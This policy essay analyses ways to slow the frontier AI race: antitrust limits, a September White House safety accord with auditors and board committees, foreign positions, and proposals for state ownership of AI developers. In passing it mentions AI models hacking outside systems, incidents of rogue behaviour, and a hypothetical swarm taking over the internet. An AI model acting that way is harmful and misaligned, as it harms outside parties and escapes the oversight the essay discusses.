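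A worthy motive is a weak defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court refused to consider the argument. The justices reasoned that if Congress thought competition made buildings dangerous, it could change the law.

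There are good reasons for this strictness. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution-control devices, and they settled without admitting guilt. An agreement to slow down on AI might protect the public, while the carmakers' alleged agreement would have harmed it, but outsiders could have trouble telling the two apart.

Even proposing a deal in public carries some antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a conference call with analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support."

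A government could give that support by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law, which takes an act of Congress. The Justice Department could also announce that it did not intend to challenge a particular agreement, although customers could still sue. The cleanest solution is a law that sets the pace for everyone, because companies that obey the same law are not making an agreement with each other. Trump's refusal ruled out that law for the time being, and Sacks's refusal ruled out the agreement. A developer could then slow down only on its own, which is the kind of slowdown its owners have most reason to avoid.

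The companies could have done more without violating antitrust law. They can lawfully share much safety research and help write testing standards, since courts weigh the benefits of such cooperation. Any developer can also let in outside evaluators without asking its rivals. In a comment on the July statement, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, urged developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

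### Does a slowdown protect the leaders?

The company leading a race has an obvious reason to want everyone to slow down. Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, notes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei published his essay. It was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

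The economic suspicion behind this is sound. If every developer released new models half as often, each model might keep the high early margins that Ball described for about twice as long, while customers waited for something better. Cartels profit in much the same way. Amodei weakened his case by promising that a coordinated slowdown would come "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

But companies that were behind also supported the idea. Altman and Musk welcomed a plan that, according to the critics, would have locked them in behind Anthropic, and senior scientists at Google and Meta had signed the July statement. Their support might also have been selfish, since a company that is behind gains when the leader slows down. Altman's position was mixed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that he put off OpenAI's stock market listing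 until the company could "make confident safety decisions", while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on the rule's design. A limit on how fast the most capable models may improve restrains the leader and gives the others time to catch up. Fixed compliance costs favor the leaders. If audits and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend 20%. Legislators can avoid much of this disadvantage by exempting small developers.

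The critics are right that Anthropic should not write the rule, but that is a poor reason to go without one. A better test of a company's sincerity is whether it supports limits that would hurt its own business. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of building its successors. A strict version of that law would restrict what Mowshowitz considers the core of Anthropic's business plan.

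### The accord of September 29

Trump invited the chief executives to the White House, and on September 29 he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies that day to use it. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on. Amazon and Microsoft, which also sell AI models, were not among the six.

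*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that these had no deadlines until the companies agreed on them with the administration on December 3.

| Commitment in September | What the companies promised in December | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
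| Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | December 31, 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Form the team | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one | December 31, 2026 |
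| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

To the administration's credit, the accord's deadlines are soon, while Illinois will not require independent audits until 2028. But the deadline for hiring an auditor comes a month before the deadline for having any standards to audit, and each company writes its own standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

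The accord also has no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, although six companies had promised that day to let an outsider do so. Amodei and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took this to mean that he considered the job done.

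Congress did not add the missing penalty. On the day of the signing, a Republican senator's objection blocked a bill by Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, that would have made safety review of AI models mandatory. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that he promised to try again. A single objection can block a request to pass a bill by unanimous consent, so the outcome is weak evidence of how a full vote would have gone.

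Earlier in September, Senate negotiators had drafted a broader bill that would have let the government block unsafe models, given developers a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions), and overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By the morning of the signing, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that progress in the technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was elusive. Congress has trouble legislating for a technology that changes this quickly, and waiting will not remove that difficulty.

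Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to deal with the companies. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC were to lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, is another of its vice chairs. The force began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents of rogue behavior (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

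### Whether the accord changes anyone's payoff

The accord mostly changes what a few people inside each company know. Companies face no penalty for breaking it, and victims gain no new right to sue. The first company to release a better model still wins the customers, so companies that gained by racing before the accord still do.

Information inside the company can still matter. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside warnings from their own staff months before its models began hacking outside systems. Those executives were in a hurry, and they could have ignored an internal audit team too. The best argument for the accord's design is that an auditor who reports to independent directors could get a warning past the executives.

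Ignoring a risk becomes more expensive once directors have a written warning about it. Suppose a model does $10 billion of damage, and an auditor's report that warned of the flaw raises the victims' chance of winning in court from 50% to 80%. The developer's expected liability rises from $5 billion to $8 billion. Directors may also be sued personally. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for overseeing food safety. A committee that meets and reads its reports would probably protect directors from such a suit, but it might not if it did nothing about the warnings.

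The promises could also be less voluntary than they look, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive the public. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the commission accused it of deceiving users about their privacy. If a developer falsely announced that an independent auditor was checking its models, the commission would have a plausible case. Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but its chairman now helps to lead the task force. Still, the commission might not bring such a case against a company in favor with the president.

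These effects all depend on auditors reporting bad news, but the companies choose and pay their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. An auditor of AI models would face the same temptation to please its customers, and would have only a handful of possible customers. Companies are also slow to reach conclusions that count against them. Several outside experts told *Fortune* that the Hugging Face attack may have crossed the threshold at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development, but as of the end of July OpenAI had not confirmed whether the attack did so.

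The accord does less to help companies learn what their rivals are doing, which they would need to know for a joint slowdown. The auditors report to each company's own board. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they may feel safer doing so because an antitrust enforcer helps run the task force. But no company has to show the others its results, as nuclear operators do, or how fast it is building its next model. Amodei's resident evaluators would come closer to providing this information, because their job includes checking whether a company keeps its promises about speed. By November Anthropic had begun working with some. The accord lets a company use an "evaluator" to meet its third commitment, so the other five could also bring in resident evaluators. That would make a slowdown much easier to arrange if the government ever wanted one.

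Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only liability, regulation and a change to the race itself would reduce the danger, because the American people bear the consequences of unsafe decisions. He is right about the companies' payoffs, but his claim is too strong, since a warning that reaches a board can prevent an accident.

### What Britain and China want

Other governments gain different amounts from the race, so they ask for different things. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure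 of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

Britain's position fits its incentives. Its best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, so most of the profit from winning the race would go abroad. But a swarm that took over the internet would do as much damage in Britain as in the United States. Britain therefore has reason to want everyone to slow down.

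Britain also has little power to slow anyone. It could pass its own law, as a parliamentary committee urged in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes some sense because a strict British law might drive developers to release their models elsewhere, and companies make a similar argument against going first.

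On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including ones for models, agents and large computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft applies to companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or an app. It also exempts technology that is already public. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

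The draft would do almost nothing to slow AI development inside China. Like the American order of June 12, it governs which foreigners may have the technology, so a Chinese developer could comply without slowing down. It might make an agreement harder to reach, since each government now treats the other's access to its models as a security problem. Neither government has offered to slow its own country's AI development.

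### Slowing down at home first

Trump's objection is strongest if an American slowdown would not slow China. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, favors pacing that the United States could begin at home and argues that this would slow China too.

Chinese developers learn from American ones by reading their research, studying their products and training new models on American models' answers. A company that follows close behind a leader avoids many failed experiments. A slowdown by American companies would plausibly slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less to copy.

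The effect of an American slowdown could depend heavily on how much Chinese progress comes from following American developers. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and work at half speed for a year, making six months of normal progress. If Chinese developers are fully independent, they make twelve months of progress and cut the lead to two months. If half of their progress comes from following the Americans, that half also slows, so they make nine months of progress and cut the lead to five months. A two-month lead might frighten any president, but a five-month lead might be acceptable in return for six extra months of safety work.

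Nobody knows the share, and it probably falls over time. Chinese companies already do original research, and they would have more reason to do it if they could no longer copy. A slowdown would also save less time if Chinese developers kept learning from models that American companies had already released. The argument is therefore stronger for a one-year slowdown than for a five-year one, and it would be stronger if American developers protected their secrets well.

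A government weighing a domestic slowdown should consider how much risk its own country's haste adds, as well as how much of its lead it would lose. As long as the most capable models are American, the first swarm able to take over the internet would probably be American too, so American restraint would remove a large part of the near-term danger, whatever China did. A president who thinks the United States is well ahead therefore has less reason to call slowing down useless.

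In November, Amodei proposed a domestic law of this kind. Besides the speed limits, it would require developers to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, accept resident evaluators, and pace frontier development. The law would apply equally to every American developer, so none would fall behind another by complying, and none would need an antitrust exemption. Amodei still rejects a pause. He thinks it is infeasible, and also undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep restricting exports to China while it negotiates.

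In September the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's escaped AI system for a deliberate attack. To agree on a common pace, the two governments would have to know how fast each other's developers are working, but neither has yet let the other's inspectors in.

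## Proposals for state ownership of AI companies

If AI developers refuse a government's request to slow down, the government could take ownership of them. Nationalization means the state taking ownership or full control of a company or its key assets, but people use the word for anything from a 5% shareholding to a secret government laboratory. These arrangements would affect racing very differently. In June 2026 both Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, said that the public should own part of the leading developers. State ownership makes AI safer only if the state can set the pace of development and takes more of the potential harm into account than the company does.

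| Form | What the state would get | Who would set the pace | Losses they would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small stake, such as 5% | A little of the profit and little influence | The company's managers | The company's own |
| Half of the shares | Half of the profit, the votes and the board seats | Managers and public directors | The company's and, if the public directors insist, the public's |
| Contracts and orders | A say in particular decisions, but no profit | Managers, within limits that officials set | The company's own, plus the penalty for disobeying |
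| A state-led project | Full control | Officials | The nation's, including what it would lose to a rival state |
| Takeover after a market collapse | A failed company | Officials who run a public laboratory | The nation's, with less commercial pressure to hurry |

### A small stake

OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares and has suggested that its American rivals do the same. According to CTV News, which relayed a *Financial Times* report of July 2, the shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth $42.6 billion at its valuation of $852 billion at the time (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The talks were at a very early stage, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

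Trump had already said that the government might take stakes in AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters in June, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts about 20 private companies in which his administration holds some kind of stake. The government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel had risen in value by nearly 400% in under a year. His officials disagree about what to do with shares in AI companies. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favors a national investment fund, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would use the shares to fund Trump Accounts, the administration's investment accounts for children (Fortune, 2026).

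The stated purpose of state ownership is to give ordinary people some of the profits from a technology that may put them out of work. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may like the idea as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

A small government stake, such as 5%, wouldn't make a developer more careful. Its private owners would still get 95% of what they gain by racing and bear 95% of what they lose in a disaster, so the balance between the two would stay the same. The government would have no real power over decisions, and as a shareholder it would owe the victims of a disaster nothing.

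The stake might make the government less careful, though. In the invented example from the start, the government wants to stop once speed adds 0.5 percentage points of risk, while the company wants to stop only at 5 points. Suppose officials count money that reaches the Treasury as an extra gain. A 5% stake adds $2.5 billion to the $100 billion they gain from speed and $50 billion to the $20 trillion they lose in a catastrophe, so they would stop at 0.51 points. With half of the company, they would stop at 0.61. The threshold rises because the government was already counting the deaths, so its shares add only part of the payoff of a company that tolerates ten times as much risk.

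The effect is small here because the imagined catastrophe is so large, but it could matter more in ordinary decisions about whether to delay a model. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which gives the government a financial reason to help it grow. Halting a release would reduce the value of the government's stake. The officials who stopped Anthropic's models in June bore almost none of the cost. Ownership would make officials think harder before giving such an order, which would help prevent mistaken orders but also discourage good ones.

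The US government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax without having any shareholder votes, so a 5% stake would add to a financial interest it already has. The more serious problem is that a stake in OpenAI alone would reward officials for favoring OpenAI over Anthropic, whereas a tax treats all companies alike. Taking the same share of every developer would reduce that problem, but CTV News reported that it was unclear whether the others would agree. An analyst at the research firm Forrester also expected other countries to demand their own shares as a condition of doing business there.

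### Half of every large AI company

Sanders's much bigger proposal, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make every large AI company pay a one-time tax in newly issued stock until the public owned half the company. A company would have to issue as many new shares as it already had, which would halve the value of existing shares. The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI hardware, advanced robotics or models above a certain size, so both Nvidia and Anthropic would have to pay. According to a summary of the bill, companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part.

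A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. Its goals would include public safety, worker welfare and financial solvency. The directors could put these goals above the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. Under Sanders's plan, unlike with a passive stake, some of the people deciding whether to release a model would have a legal mandate to consider harm to the public.

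In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office quotes him as saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down." Half of the board's votes might not give them that ability. A tied vote fails, so the public directors could block anything that needed the board's approval, but they could not make managers stop work the board had already approved. They could control the pace of training if each new run needed a vote, but if managers could train models on their own authority, the public directors could only object.

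The bill would also prevent a joint slowdown, because it bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in ways that coordinate how they compete or have the effect of doing so. American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when every public director has the same goals, and fears industry-wide coordination.

Some evidence supports the fear that shared owners weaken competition. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, studied American airlines, which had many of the same large investors. A 2009 merger of two investment firms increased common ownership on some routes more than on others, and ticket prices rose more on the routes where it increased more. The paper estimated that common ownership had raised fares by 3% to 7%, though other economists dispute the result. If shared owners do weaken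 competition, that could ease an AI race, although it would hurt air travelers. Sanders could exempt agreements about safety and speed from his ban, which would give the commission a power that the companies asked the government for in September and didn't get.

The bill's other purpose could work against a slowdown. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, and that paying out 5% of it each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make these payments. If the fund sold none, the money would have to come from dividends, and the companies would have to pay all their shareholders a total of $700 billion a year. Public spending would then depend on AI companies making enormous profits soon.

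Voters would notice if the payments fell. After Governor Bill Walker cut Alaska's oil dividend roughly in half in 2016, he became one of the least popular governors in the country and later abandoned his re-election campaign. If a pause cut AI payments by a fifth, a family of four would lose $800 a year and would know whom to blame.

In their June 2026 essay *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders raise a similar objection. They argue that public ownership would give the government reasons to remove regulations and suppress competition, and that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. They would prefer to tax data centers' energy use or the output of AI models, and to build public models that compete with private ones. They cite Apertus, a Swiss public model that is more open than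 the leading commercial models but much less capable.

Norway's example supports only part of their case. Its government collects more of its oil money through a 78% tax than through dividends, so a tax can create the same dependence. A tax on energy or output would at least make AI more expensive to use, which might slow its growth a little.

Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and it went to the Senate Finance Committee on June 18 (BillTrack50, 2026). Sam Altman told Sanders that he favored public equity but couldn't support 50% (Fortune, 2026). Companies would probably argue in court that the tax is a seizure of property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) answers the complaint of unfairness by arguing that executives who predict devastating job losses can hardly object to sharing the gains.

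Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which improves the prospects of Sanders's ideas, though Trump can veto any bill until January 2029. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders will return in January with a separate bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The two bills conflict, because the public fund would lose $2.3 trillion if a ban cut the companies' value by a third. If Congress wanted both, it would do better to pass the ban first.

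### Control without ownership

Writers who use the term "soft nationalization" expect the state to gradually increase its control over companies it does not own. Officials might first impose security rules and place inspectors inside a company, then require approval for each very large training run, and finally gain a say in who runs the company. Some of this has already happened. In June the US government temporarily stopped two of Anthropic's models and made OpenAI delay a release. According to Lichtenberg, a June 2 executive order also asked, but did not require, developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day review before release.

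Under this kind of control, a developer keeps its profits and can lose no more than its own value in a disaster, so it has as much incentive to go fast as before. The difference is that the government penalizes it for going faster than allowed. Officials receive no share of the profit beyond ordinary taxes, so they have less reason than an owner to allow faster development. However, they may not understand what they are approving, and the company, which knows more than anyone else about the risk of its next model, earns more by understating it.

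A golden share is a special share that gives its holder a written veto over certain decisions and little or no claim on profits. The US government received one when Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, and it covers matters such as closing plants and moving jobs abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could carry a veto over training runs above a certain size. The state would then have power over the dangerous decisions but receive no dividends, which is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's 5%.

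Officials' use of the steel share is less encouraging. Within three months of getting it, they stopped the company from ending work at a plant in Granite City, Illinois, which employed about 800 people. Saving jobs wins votes in a way that preventing a disaster, as Andrew Leigh points out, does not.

### One national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state-led project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running a project to build superintelligence. The leading companies would join more or less voluntarily, a few hundred of their researchers would move to a secure site, and the government would oversee the work much as the Pentagon oversees fighter jet production. The companies could keep selling civilian products.

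Aschenbrenner thinks that start-ups cannot protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no private chief executive should control technology that could decide a war. He also thinks companies racing each other will not stop to fix safety problems. If a single project had a lead of a year or two, it could spend some of that time on safety.

The US government has not started such a project. In November 2024 a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the White House also compared to the Manhattan Project. The mission partners with AI developers to give national laboratories AI tools and computing power for scientific research, but it doesn't take over the companies.

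A single national project, unlike one of several competing companies, could stop without losing customers to a domestic rival. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model illustrates the benefit of having fewer competitors. In the model, each team chooses a safety level s = µ/(en), where µ is the range of skill, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. If four American companies and one Chinese company are racing, with µ = 1 and e = 0.4, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If the four American companies merge, only two teams remain, and both choose full safety.

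That assumes the teams dislike each other no more than before. A company may not mind much if a competitor wins, but rival governments might see each other's victory as a disaster. If the merger raised enmity from 0.4 to 1, both teams would again choose a safety level of 0.5, so nationalization would not have made them any more careful. The model leaves out one advantage of merging. The merged project would have more computing power than any of the four companies, so it might be further ahead and have less reason to hurry.

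China might respond to an American government AI project by starting its own. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that a Manhattan Project for AI could provoke rivals to sabotage it. A secret project would also make a joint slowdown harder, because each government would need to see that the other had slowed down.

The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for expecting a state to pause when it could. The United States began it out of fear that Germany would build a bomb, but by late 1944 Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, and he is usually said to be the only scientist who quit for reasons of conscience. The work continued because by then the government had other uses for the bomb.

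However, governments have paused later on. In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed. They could do this partly because each government controlled its own weapons laboratories, with no private companies to persuade, and could detect most of the others' explosions. Nobody can yet detect a training run in another country as reliably, so state ownership would supply only one of these conditions.

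### Taking over companies that fail

Schneier and Nathan Sanders think there are better ways to share and steer AI than taking half of the developers' stock, but they would have the state take over the companies entirely if investors gave up on them. They argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an essay of August 2026, that the companies may never make lasting profits, because their models are costly to train and go out of date within months, and free rivals are close behind. In a takeover, the government would turn the companies' research into national laboratories and run their computers as a public utility. Investors and executives would get no generous payoff, and researchers would earn civil-service pay.

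A public laboratory of this kind would have no share price to protect. Its managers could limit training to what seemed worth the cost to the public, and could stop competing companies from repeating one another's work. But the takeover would happen only after investors had stopped funding rapid development, when much of the race might already be over. The proposal would do little about a race between profitable companies.

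The government would also have to decide what to do with the companies' debts. Anthropic's computing commitments average about $45 billion a year. Schneier and Sanders put the federal research budget at $200 billion, so honoring these contracts would take almost a quarter of it. Letting the company go through bankruptcy before the takeover would cancel many of the contracts, but some staff would leave during the proceedings.

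This plan depends on investors giving up on AI companies. Anthropic, which would be the hardest company to take over, raised $94 billion in November, so that condition is a long way off there.

### How public owners have behaved

All of these plans assume that a public owner would take more care than a private one. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) tested a similar assumption in *When Governments Regulate Governments* by comparing how well publicly and privately owned facilities in the United States obeyed environmental law. Their data covered more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

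Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break the Clean Air Act and 20% more likely to commit a serious violation. When they broke the rules, they were 20% less likely to pay a fine. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones.

Konisky and Teodoro explain this by the incentives of public bodies. A city that runs a water system cannot easily go bankrupt or leave the business, taxpayers pay its fines, and its officials can ask other politicians for relief. The comparison is observational, and some of the differences may arise because cities end up owning the facilities that are hardest to run. But the differences appear under both laws and in several kinds of facility, which is evidence against the idea that public owners are naturally careful.

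Nuclear power provides evidence about how the profit motive affects safety. From 1999, American utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Most of the sellers were private too, but state regulators had set their prices to cover their costs, so they lost less money from a day of lost production. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared changes in emergency shutdowns, fires, workers' radiation doses and other safety measures at the sold reactors with changes over the same years at the others. Safety did not get worse at the sold reactors, and it improved on several measures, even though they produced more electricity.

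Hausman's result suggests that a strong profit motive is compatible with safety when owners lose money on unsafe plants, but an AI company may not lose money when its model is misused. Inspectors worked at every reactor before and after the sales, so the study is better evidence for combining profit with close public supervision than for leaving companies alone.

US nuclear weapons production may be the most relevant precedent, because the government owned a dangerous technology while racing a rival state. It built plants to make plutonium and uranium for bombs and hired companies to run them. The Department of Energy now estimates that cleaning up the contamination at its sites, mostly from weapons production, will cost more than $500 billion, about thirty times the most that the whole American reactor industry would owe after one accident. The estimate has grown over the past decade, even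 though the department spends around $8 billion a year on cleanup.

Much of the waste is at Hanford in Washington State, where the government stored 56 million gallons of it in 177 underground tanks. About a third of the tanks have probably leaked. In December 1949 the plant deliberately released some 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, to help the military learn to detect Soviet plutonium factories. That was hundreds of times as much as escaped at Three Mile Island. People who lived downwind learned of the release in 1986.

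The government could in principle have counted all of those people as its own citizens. Its officials instead put the rivalry first, and secrecy let them avoid defending that choice. Taxpayers are now paying the resulting costs, decades after those officials left office.

### Concentrated power and other objections

People who distrust governments more than companies worry most about concentrated power. David Sacks, quoted by Lichtenberg, warned that nationalization would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward" and could end in Chinese-style social control. He also called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates the worry. Anthropic could refuse to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans because it was a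 private company, which it could not have done under state ownership.

Defenders of public ownership reply that someone will hold this power anyway. Aschenbrenner trusts courts, elections and a military chain of command more than the judgment of a chief executive. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. Sanders's bill is meant to spread the power out. No party could hold more than four of the seven seats on its commission, the president could remove members only for misconduct or neglect, and the commission would have to publish its votes every three months.

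These safeguards may not last, because in recent years the US Supreme Court has let presidents remove the heads of several agencies that Congress had tried to protect in the same way. Publishing votes would help more, because journalists and voters could see whether the public directors had supported a risky release. A secret project would have no such check, so voters would have the least oversight of the forms of ownership that could best pause a race.

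Another objection is that a government regulates its own property poorly. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up because it was regulating badly. State ownership also removes much of the threat of lawsuits. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about damage from a military plane's sonic boom, the Supreme Court held that victims cannot sue the federal government under strict liability. Federal law also bars punitive damages against the government. People who blamed their cancers on atomic tests in Nevada lost in court in 1987, and Congress didn't agree to compensate them until 1990. A national AI project would escape most of the liability rules that Gabriel Weil wants for private developers.

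An independent regulator can partly fix the conflict of interest that arises when a state regulates a company it owns. After the Fukushima disaster, the Japanese government took a majority of the votes in TEPCO, the utility that owned the plant, and needed it to earn money to compensate the victims. The obvious way was to restart another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. But the nuclear regulator that Japan had set up in 2012 barred TEPCO from operating that plant from 2021 to 2023 because of security lapses. A public AI developer would need a regulator at least as willing to act against the state's financial interests, in a different part of the government, with staff who understood the models.

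The last objection is that the best people would leave. Most federal salaries are capped at around $200,000, while Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million in 2025. Senator Sanders's bill would also make it harder to pay employees in shares, because a company would have to give the public fund as much stock as it gave them. Schneier and Nathan Sanders accept that some people would leave.

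The state could get around the civil service salary limit by hiring through private contractors, which run most national laboratories and can pay more. A government ready to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI could afford good salaries, and some researchers would prefer to work without commercial pressure. Advocates of a slower race might not mind if departures slowed a national project somewhat. But if the researchers who left joined a Chinese developer, or a private American one that the law did not cover, the state would own the slower competitor and have less influence over the pace of the race than before.
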